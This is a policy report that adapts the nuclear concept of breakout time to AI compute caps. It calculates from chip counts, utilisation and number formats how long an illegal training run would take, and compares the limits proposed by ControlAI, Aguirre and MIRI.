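# Compute Caps and Breakout Time: Limiting Hardware Throughput to Slow Illegal AI Training Runs

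## What a compute cap is and what breakout time means

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a company, a state or a data centre may perform in a given time. Most such caps are proposed as part of international agreements to slow or pause development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

Training a model takes a certain number of calculations, and hardware can perform only so many per second. Suppose a forbidden model needs 10²⁶ calculations. A data centre that performs 10¹⁹ useful calculations per second finishes the job in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. With a tenth of the hardware, the same job takes ten times as long, a little over three years. Someone could still build the forbidden model under a cap, but it would take longer, which gives the authorities more time to find the project and stop it.

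Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The *throughput* of a set of chips is the speed at which they can compute, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). No large group of chips sustains its peak throughput for months, because some chips fail and all of them spend part of their time waiting for data. *Utilisation* is the share of peak throughput that does useful training work. At 40% utilisation, the data centre in the example would need chips with a combined peak throughput of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Because chips differ from one another, analysts often convert them into *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the throughput of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

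Developers train a large model in stages. In *pre-training*, the first and largest stage, the model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Later stages, called *post-training*, refine its abilities. *Inference* means running the finished model to produce outputs. Pre-training, post-training and inference can all run on the same chips, which complicates any rule about training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing AI laws that assumed more capable models would come from more pre-training, just as companies were turning to heavier computation at inference.

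### Limits on the total and limits on the speed

Regulators would ideally restrict what a model can do, but nobody knows that until the model has been trained, and by then containing it may be impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted an example international AI agreement, gives this reason for using FLOP in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A law can set a FLOP limit before the dangerous model exists.

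A *training limit* bans any single training run above a certain total of FLOP, or requires a licence for it. The law already uses such totals, though mainly to decide which developers have extra duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) traces the first such threshold to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for another. California's legislature passed a third, but the governor vetoed it.

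A training limit makes some runs illegal but doesn't restrict how fast someone could carry one out. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but doesn't limit hardware. A company may still own a data centre that performs 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s, because serving customers is legal and takes a lot of hardware. If the company breaks the treaty, it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in under twelve days. Inspectors who visit once a month could miss the entire run.

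A *throughput cap* deals with this by limiting the FLOP/s that a facility, owner or licence holder may have or use. If the treaty had also limited the company to 10¹⁸ useful FLOP/s, the same violation would have taken more than three years. Without a training limit, however, an owner could legally exceed any total by running for long enough at the permitted speed.

The two rules therefore work best together, and some proposals combine them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them. Four give numerical limits, and two of those would cap both total compute in FLOP and speed in FLOP/s.

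### The nuclear origin of breakout time

In nuclear policy, *breakout time* is a measure of how long a violation would take. It is the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that, for uranium, analysts usually take "enough" to be 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a benchmark of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

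Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), much as AI developers measure computation in FLOP. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, the Washington Institute, a think tank, calculated how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Starting from natural uranium, this takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges, and its latest model performed 1 SWU a year. At that rate, the work would take six to seven months. Iran also had a stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%, and starting from that would have cut the time to three months.

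So breakout time depended on how fast Iran could enrich and on how much of the work it had already done. The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), restricted both. US negotiators had instructions to push breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The US government published figures for what they obtained, in The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* and in a separate list of the deal's parameters from the White House:

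| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Highest permitted enrichment | no agreed long-term limit | 3.67% |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | 12 months or more |

The centrifuge limit works just like a throughput cap. In *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, the Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that, with the stockpile held at 300 kg, Iran would need 13 times as many centrifuges to cut breakout time from 12 months to four weeks. As in the training example, finishing in a thirteenth of the time takes 13 times as many machines.

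But the cut in centrifuges alone would not have extended breakout time to a full year. Iran went from 19,000 machines to 6,104, roughly a threefold cut, which by this proportion stretches two or three months to six to nine months. The smaller stockpile must have accounted for the rest. A stockpile's enrichment level matters even more than its size. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort of reaching weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association, so a modest stock at that level can undo much of what a limit on centrifuges achieves.

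Iran's breakout time did not stay at a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding some of its limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that by May 2025, before Israeli and US air strikes on the nuclear sites, US defence intelligence put breakout time at "probably less than one week". It also reports that State Department officials thought even a full return to the deal's limits would have given less than a year, because Iran had meanwhile learned to operate better centrifuges. This is directly relevant to AI, because restoring limits on equipment does not remove the knowledge gained in the meantime.

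### How far the comparison with AI goes

The best reason to borrow the concept is that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are a scarce physical input that inspectors can count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, such as data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy and share. Authorities can detect large collections of chips, keep them from particular buyers and measure what they can do.

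The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one manufacturer, TSMC, produces almost all advanced logic chips. An authority that monitored a few factories could account for nearly every new AI chip.

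Chips that already exist are much harder to account for. Before the deal, Iran's roughly 19,000 centrifuges were at two known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from the research institute Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. They expect that further work could trace many of the others but would leave about a million unaccounted for. A throughput cap constrains *declared hardware*, the chips that authorities know about and may monitor. For a run on undeclared hardware, breakout time depends on how many chips the violator has hidden, whatever the legal cap.

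Nuclear analysts call this problem "sneak-out". The one-year figure for Iran assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use a secret one. The possibility of sneak-out is probably the most serious objection to using breakout time as a measure of safety.

Compute caps also differ from limits on enriched uranium in how they affect lawful use. A state that gives up highly enriched uranium loses little that its civilian economy needs, since power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to less than 5%. No similar threshold separates lawful from illegal uses of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, treats customer services, research into stronger models and safety research as competing uses of the same chips. A cap low enough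 to slow illegal training may therefore also reduce services that nobody wants to forbid, unless the rule can distinguish between uses.

AI models can also help build their successors, whereas half-enriched uranium doesn't make a centrifuge spin faster. Gan assumes that research with a given amount of compute goes ten times as fast once AI surpasses human scientists in every field as it did when AI could only automate machine-learning engineering. Nobody has measured this speedup, but its direction is plausible, and it means that breakout time depends on which models the violator already has. The Iran deal separately restricted the nearest nuclear counterpart, the stockpile of enriched uranium, but a throughput cap doesn't restrict existing models.

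AI also has no fixed equivalent of the 25-kilogram benchmark, because the training compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers improve their methods (a trend known as rising *algorithmic efficiency*). Some worrying abilities don't need a giant run at all. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) mentions AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts protein structures better than people can. Its developers used fewer than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

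A country with enough enriched uranium for a bomb must still turn the gas into a metal core and assemble a weapon, which would take several months or longer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Governments would have had some of that time to intervene, although Iran could have done part of the weapons work in parallel with enrichment. With AI, there seems to be much less time to intervene after breakout. If breakout ends when the violator has the forbidden model, the violator can copy the model and start using it immediately. A compute cap therefore has to provide nearly all of its delay before that point.

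### The condition that a cap must meet

For AI, breakout time runs from the start of a violation until the violator has the forbidden model. *Response time* is the time authorities need to detect the violation, confirm it, decide what to do and stop it. A cap works only if breakout time is longer than response time.

In an invented example of this test, authorities need 90 days to notice a suspicious facility, 30 to confirm what it is doing, 30 to agree on a response and 10 to shut it down, for a total of 160 days. The data centre in the opening example finishes its run in 116 days, so a cap that permits it has failed, even if the authorities follow their plan. Halving the permitted hardware would lengthen the run to about 231 days, leaving 71 to spare. The authorities could also stop the run in time by responding faster, for instance by cutting detection from 90 days to 20.

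The Iran deal followed the same logic. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the one-year goal was meant to allow time "to generate an international response", according to the Congressional Research Service. JINSA (2022), an American advocacy think tank, thought a breakout time below two months could be too short for the United States and its partners to detect a rush to build a bomb and respond effectively. AI has no settled figure for how long breakout time should be.

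Gan states a closely related condition mathematically. Two powers pause their AI development, and the one that is behind secretly resumes. The leader keeps its lead only if the time it takes to detect the breach and restart its own programme is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up (unless the pause is due to end sooner). In Gan's illustrative scenario, the follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Detection that takes ten months is fast enough at first but too slow a year later. The catch-up time shrinks because the scenario lets installed compute double every six months throughout the pause. A throughput cap that held would remove this cause, which is a reason to cap hardware as well as ban large runs, though better algorithms would continue to shorten the time.

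Breakout time is also an estimate. The Arms Control Association reported that estimates for Iran in June 2020 ranged from three to six months, partly because outsiders did not know how well the newer centrifuges worked. Anyone who sets a compute cap will be similarly unsure about a violator's chips, utilisation and methods. It is sensible to compare the shortest plausible breakout time with the longest plausible response time, because a cap that leaves enough time to respond only in the average case would fail against a capable violator or with a slow bureaucracy.

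## Calculating how long an illegal run would take

Four quantities determine how long a training run lasts: the training compute, the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation.

duration = training compute / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Regulators already use the same relationship to calculate compute instead of time. The AI Act requires some companies to estimate their models' training compute, and the European Commission's guidelines (2025) let them do this by multiplying the number of chips by the time the chips ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. In one of the guidelines' examples, a company trained an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip than the H100. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10²³ FLOP.

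Developers can also estimate training compute from a model's design. For many large language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values that the model learns) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the Commission calculates 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. An authority that knows what sort of model it wants to prevent can therefore estimate the numerator of the formula in advance.

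An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP/s, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The times below are calculated from the formula and are not published estimates.

| H100s at 40% utilisation | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
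| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B is a check on the formula. Epoch AI's table of training runs lists it at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 89 days. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, for which the formula gives 67 days at 40% utilisation. The real run took a third longer, which implies an average utilisation of about 30%.

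An error of that size is normal. The Commission asks companies only for estimates accurate to within 30%, even though companies know their own chips and utilisation. A 30% error in the training compute would change the 289 days to between 202 and 376. An outside authority would usually have to guess the other inputs as well.

### Working back from a duration to a cap

To design a cap, an authority chooses the duration first and solves for the hardware.

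number of chips = training compute / (duration × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

For 10²⁶ FLOP to take one year at 40% utilisation, the violator must have no more than about 8,000 H100-equivalents. Their combined peak throughput is about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. (This too is arithmetic from the formula.)

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes inspecting chips for evidence of illegal training, calculates how many H100s would be needed to complete various runs in a year. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take ten, and a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4,030. The formula gives about 10,000 for the larger run at 40% utilisation. The paper's figure is lower because it assumes that violators use every FLOP their chips can perform. No real developer manages this, but overestimating a violator's efficiency only makes the cap stricter than necessary,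 while underestimating it would leave the authority with less time than it planned for.

The formula also assumes the violator has the same chips from start to finish. That may not be true, since Epoch AI believes developers can add chips in the middle of a run with some engineering effort. The Commission's guidelines handle such runs by calculating the compute for each period separately and adding up the results.

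If hardware grows at a steady rate g, a run that would take time L on the starting hardware takes ln(1 + gL)/g. With the six-month doubling in Gan's scenario, g is about 0.116 per month, so a run that would have taken 12 months on the starting hardware takes 7.5 months, and one that would have taken ten years takes 23 months.

A long breakout time therefore depends on authorities enforcing the cap throughout the run. A violator who starts small and keeps buying hardware does most of the computing near the end, so without that enforcement, a cap that appears to guarantee a decade guarantees much less. The same arithmetic applies to a legal cap that rises on a schedule.

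### Number formats, utilisation and newer chips

Chips calculate faster when they store numbers less precisely. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If utilisation stays the same, a violator who trains in 8-bit completes 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s in about 145 days instead of 289.

The gain from 8-bit arithmetic can be less than a doubling. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the costs of two Chinese AI companies that trained on the H800, a variant of the H100. They assumed that 8-bit arithmetic raised the chip's peak speed by only about half. Less precise numbers can also make training unstable, so not every run can switch. But some developers do train with 8-bit arithmetic, as in the case of MiniMax-M2, a model in Denain and Wu's sample.

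A training limit gives no protection against a switch to lower precision. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit operations has the same total as before and reaches it sooner.

A throughput cap must specify a number format, or the same hardware could be both legal and illegal. The format also affects the conversion between chips. At 300 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 is worth about 0.3 H100-equivalents. But the A100 has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its value falls to about 0.15 if the comparison uses the H100's 8-bit speed. Owners of old chips would prefer the second conversion, and owners of new chips the first. The safest approach is to rate each chip at its highest speed in any format usable for training, since a violator will choose the fastest format.

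Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends that laws refer to "operations" rather than floating-point operations, because developers may train with integers instead. He also recommends using "FLOP" for a total, to avoid confusion with FLOP per second. Confusing the two could cause serious problems in a treaty that limits both a total and a speed.

Utilisation is harder to estimate than peak speed because it depends on how well engineers organise the work. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training on H800s. This is lower than Epoch AI's usual range because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly, both within the chip and between chips. Two chips that count as equal under a cap on peak FLOP/s can therefore train models at different speeds.

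Utilisation may also be rising. Epoch AI found that it grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models for which it had estimates, although the 90% confidence interval included no increase. An authority that can count chips still cannot stop engineers from using them more efficiently.

The table below shows how strongly these two inputs affect the cap. Each figure is the number of H100s that would take one year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, again calculated from the formula. The calculation assumes that 8-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's speed.

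| Utilisation | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15,900 | 7,900 |
| 40% | 7,900 | 4,000 |
| 60% | 5,300 | 2,600 |
| 100% | 3,200 | 1,600 |

All of these caps are meant to make an illegal run take a year, but the largest is ten times the smallest. The bottom row is unrealistic, but a skilled violator could plausibly reach the row above it. An authority that wants to be confident that a run would take at least a year should therefore allow no more than about 2,600 H100s. If it allows 8,000 and the violator trains in 8-bit at 60% utilisation, the run takes four months.

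Newer chips have more throughput per unit, which is the main reason to cap FLOP/s instead of the number of chips. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs (AI chips that Google designs) in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Their combined throughput doubled to two million H100-equivalents, so the average chip had the throughput of about 2.5 H100s. If the law allowed 8,000 chips of any kind, a violator could use 8,000 of these TPUs to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days, compared with a year on H100s.

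A limit on the number of chips would also weaken over time, even if everyone obeyed it. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the growth in training compute, the chips in the largest training runs have become about 1.41 times faster each year since 2018. At that rate, the breakout time for a fixed number of up-to-date chips would halve in two years. A limit in FLOP/s avoids this problem if inspectors can rate each new chip correctly.

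### What happens before and after the main run

The formula covers only the time chips spend on the run. A developer also has to obtain and install the chips, test its methods in smaller experiments, recover from failures, and refine the model in post-training. These stages can take longer than the run. But breakout time starts with the violation, so any stage the violator can lawfully complete beforehand doesn't add to it.

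Under a throughput cap, breakout time includes the time spent obtaining and installing excess chips, because owning too many is already a violation. If the only rule is a training limit, that time doesn't count because owning the chips is legal.

That time could be long for the largest projects. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the lead time, because bigger projects take longer to build. However, the estimate describes the whole stock of compute at companies like OpenAI, which already had more than $15 billion worth. A violator who needs a few thousand chips faces a much smaller task. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter had 250 times the throughput of 8,000 H100s, so a violator who diverted 0.4% of them would have enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Collecting the chips discreetly might take months, but that delay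 helps only if the authorities have some chance of noticing.

Experiments and other development work use far more computing than the final training run. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Spending is still more useful for calculating time, since companies typically pay for chips by the hour, which makes a share of spending roughly a share of chip time. A violator who had to repeat a programme like OpenAI's on a fixed set of chips would need about ten times as long as for the final run alone.

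Developers have good reason to do this work first. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it starts a long and costly pre-training run. A violator would have even more reason to be sure, because a failed run would give the authorities more time to find the project.

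But an authority should not count on these extra years. Most experiments are much smaller than the final run, so each may stay below the training limit. The Commission's guidelines also don't count exploratory research towards a model's training compute if it only teaches the developers something. Unless the agreement restricts research too, a violator could lawfully spend years on experiments and break the law only when it starts the final run.

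A violator can also learn from others. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by reading publications, studying rival models or training on their outputs. If so, final runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's spending fits this prediction but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu rightly say that three companies are too few to settle the question.

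Cutting hardware also slows experiments less than it slows a final run, at least if Gan's model is realistic. Gan assumes that a developer needs four times the compute to double the pace of research. On that assumption, a tenfold cut in hardware makes the final run take ten times as long but slows research only about threefold.

Failures always lengthen breakout time because they happen during the run. Developers save copies of the model at intervals, so a chip failure loses only the work done since the last copy. If failures and restarts waste a tenth of the calendar time, the 289-day run takes 321 days. Utilisation estimates based on the length of a real run, like the one for Llama 3.1-405B above, already include these losses, so adding them again would count them twice.

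Post-training can take a larger share of the time than of the compute. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the compute goes into the attempts, which are a form of inference and use chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If post-training takes 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the pre-training total in the earlier example, it lasts 116 days on 10,000 H100s at 10% utilisation, extending the project from 289 days to 405.

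Newer hardware may shorten this part more than its FLOP/s would indicate. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models on tasks that take many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would presumably benefit from this growth.

Even a leading company cannot always speed up post-training by adding chips. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because post-training offered better returns, but OpenAI could not readily expand it to the scale of GPT-4.5. With a model that large, OpenAI would have run short of time and of compute for experiments. A violator would probably face similar delays unless it had rehearsed post-training on smaller, lawful models.

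There is another reason not to rely on post-training for extra time. Once pre-training ends, the violator has a file that it can copy and finish training on other hardware. Authorities who arrive during post-training might seize the original data centre and still fail to secure the model.

Part of the main run can be legal too. If a treaty bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and the dangerous model needs 10²⁶, the first tenth of the run is legal, and the illegal part still takes 260 of the 289 days. If the limit is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, the illegal part takes only 145 days, because the violator has already done half of the work legally, much as Iran had with its stockpile of enriched uranium.

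*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* deals with the same problem in its inspection scheme. Chips would log fragments of the model during training, and inspectors would look for these fragments. Those logged before the run crosses the limit don't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. The scheme therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, and the paper advises authorities who want to catch a run before it reaches a given size to set their threshold at a fraction of that size. This advice also applies to breakout time, because the further the training limit is below the dangerous level, the more of the run is illegal and the more time the authorities have.

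### How long real runs last

Companies that could choose their hardware freely have mostly kept their largest runs to about three months. The table shows the training compute and actual duration of five models from Epoch AI's list. The last column gives the calculated time each run would take on 8,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Actual duration | Duration on 8,000 H100s |
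|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days | 1 day |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days | 76 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days | 181 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days | 137 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days | 3.5 years |

A cap of 8,000 H100s would make a run like Grok 3's take fourteen times as long, but it would not slow a repeat of GPT-4's training run, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with less throughput than the cap allows. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take five years under the same cap.

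Training runs have lengthened over the years. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest when published. Their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Among notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, it grew more slowly, by a factor of 1.2 a year. Epoch AI expects the growth to end around 2027, when frontier runs reach about nine months and longer ones stop making economic sense.

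The large runs in the table did not get longer after GPT-4. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, training compute rose about seventeenfold while the duration fell slightly, so faster hardware accounted for the whole increase. These are only a few models, and they don't refute the longer trend. Epoch AI's list of durations also has no frontier run more recent than Grok 3, so it cannot show whether the runs of 2026 last three months or six.

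Epoch AI also broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 by factor. Each year, the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69, training time by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. The figure for training time differs from the 1.4 above because this analysis covers a different period and set of models. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the total growth.

More and faster chips accounted for the other two thirds, and a throughput cap is designed to stop both. Together they raised the throughput of a frontier run by about 2.4 times a year. At that pace, without a cap, the time needed for a run of any fixed size would halve roughly every ten months. If a cap held, a developer could increase training compute only by training for longer.

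Violators may well be willing to train for ten months. Runs of about that length are technically feasible: OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2 trained for 296 days, according to Epoch AI's list, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its language model Falcon-180B for 180 days. Lawful developers prefer shorter runs partly because rivals might overtake them during a long one. A violator whose rivals are obeying a pause has less to fear from a slow run, apart from discovery.

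## The limits that have been proposed and the times they imply

Three detailed proposals set numerical limits on training compute and hardware, and all aim to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The first is *A Narrow Path*, by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. ControlAI expects the plan's first phase, if governments carry it out correctly, to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent the development of both superintelligence and AI that only matches humans in general ability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's example agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence,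 possibly for decades.

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, proposes that developers need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that data centres and cloud providers need one to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments generally, gives the same thresholds. *A Narrow Path* reportedly adds bans above 10²⁷ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, though neither of the shorter documents includes them.

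The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* give Aguirre's figures as an example of how the United States could begin. Developers would have to register any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and clusters of chips capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need stricter verification. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Outside monitored facilities, they would also ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

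The table shows how long hardware at each limit would take to reach the total paired with it. MIRI's hardware limit is a number of chips, so its rows use the H100's 8-bit peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each chip.

| Proposal | Rule above the limits | Total (FLOP) | Speed or hardware | Time at full utilisation | Time at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
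| *A Narrow Path* | Ban (reported) | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Registration or extra verification | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 116 days | 289 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, for running a model | 116 days, if the speed limit covered training | 289 days, if the speed limit covered training |
| MIRI agreement | Monitoring | 10²² | 16 H100-equivalents | 4 days | 9 days |
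| MIRI agreement | Ban on the run | 10²⁴ | 16 H100-equivalents | 1 year | 2.5 years |

ControlAI's two pairs of limits imply the same time because both the total compute limit and the speed limit are a hundred times as high in the second pair. The same is true of Aguirre's pairs.

All of these times start from the run's first calculation. Under each proposal, a developer who secretly plans to exceed the limit is already breaking the rules at that point. ControlAI would require a licence from anyone aiming to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, Aguirre's registration rule applies to runs that the developer estimates will exceed the limit, and MIRI's agreement requires approval in advance. Inspectors would still struggle to prove the violation before the run crosses the limit.

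### How large the permitted hardware is

ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is the peak speed of about 100 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, which would cost roughly $3 million at $30,000 each. The licence requirement would therefore cover many companies and universities that have never trained a frontier model. Aguirre's limits of 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s correspond to about 1,000 and 100,000 H100s. ControlAI's reported ban at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would limit a site to about 10,000 H100s, fewer than the 16,384 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

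Neither ControlAI's two documents nor Aguirre's appendixes specify a number format. If regulators rated chips by their 16-bit speed, a violator who trained in 8-bit could halve the times in the first four rows of the table, and a laboratory with 60 H100s would not need the licence ControlAI proposes.

The proposals differ even more in the totals they would ban. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a training run up to about twice as large as Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as MIRI would allow, and even GPT-4, from 2023, took about 21 times as much.

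Whom each ban would affect depends on the cost of a run at its limit. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at $70–100 million. At that rate, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost up to a billion dollars. A ban at that level would restrict a few of the richest companies and states, while MIRI's would also restrict start-ups and well-funded university groups.

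### What each speed limit restricts

Of the three proposals, only *A Narrow Path* clearly caps the hardware speed of every data centre, with a reported ban at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. ControlAI's lower figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is the threshold for needing a licence. Licence holders may exceed it but must track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. ControlAI says the purpose is to stop people from misusing large amounts of computing power for unregulated AI development.

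Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to inference. The appendixes define a model's *inference compute rate* as the compute used to produce its next output, divided by the time between outputs. A company could therefore own a cluster capable of 10²¹ FLOP/s as long as it did not run a model above the limit. If it used the whole cluster for training, it would reach the banned total of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days at full utilisation. The 116 days in the table would apply only if governments extended the limit from running models to owning hardware.

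The definition also leaves some doubt about whether popular services would break the limit. By the appendixes' approximation, the rate for a model running steadily is about the total speed of its cluster, so a chatbot that served millions of people on 200,000 H100s would break the limit. But the exact definition seems to let regulators treat each conversation as a separate series of outputs, in which case no conversation would come close. An agreement would have to settle which reading applies, because the rates they give differ by several orders of magnitude.

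Keep the Future Human discusses both of Aguirre's limits as ways to avoid building superintelligence. The limit on inference covers a risk that a throughput cap on training would not cover. With enough hardware, an owner could run a legally trained model much faster than any human thinks, and perhaps get abilities from it that the training limit was meant to prevent.

For training, Aguirre relies on the rule for clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Chips in these clusters would report their activity to a remote "governor" and need its regular permission to continue. The governor could license a fixed amount of computation at a time and stop the work by withholding the next allowance. The size of each allowance matters because a day's allowance on a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly enough to reach the registration threshold.

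MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents caps throughput for everyone outside the monitored facilities, to bring all larger groups of chips under inspection. Companies could have far more hardware inside the facilities, where inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the agreement also provides for restrictions on the chips' speed and precision.

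These differences can be easy to miss when a proposal uses the phrase "compute cap". An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti of ControlAI co-wrote, used the phrase for what this report calls a training limit, a ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold.

### Slow unlicensed sites and fast licensed ones

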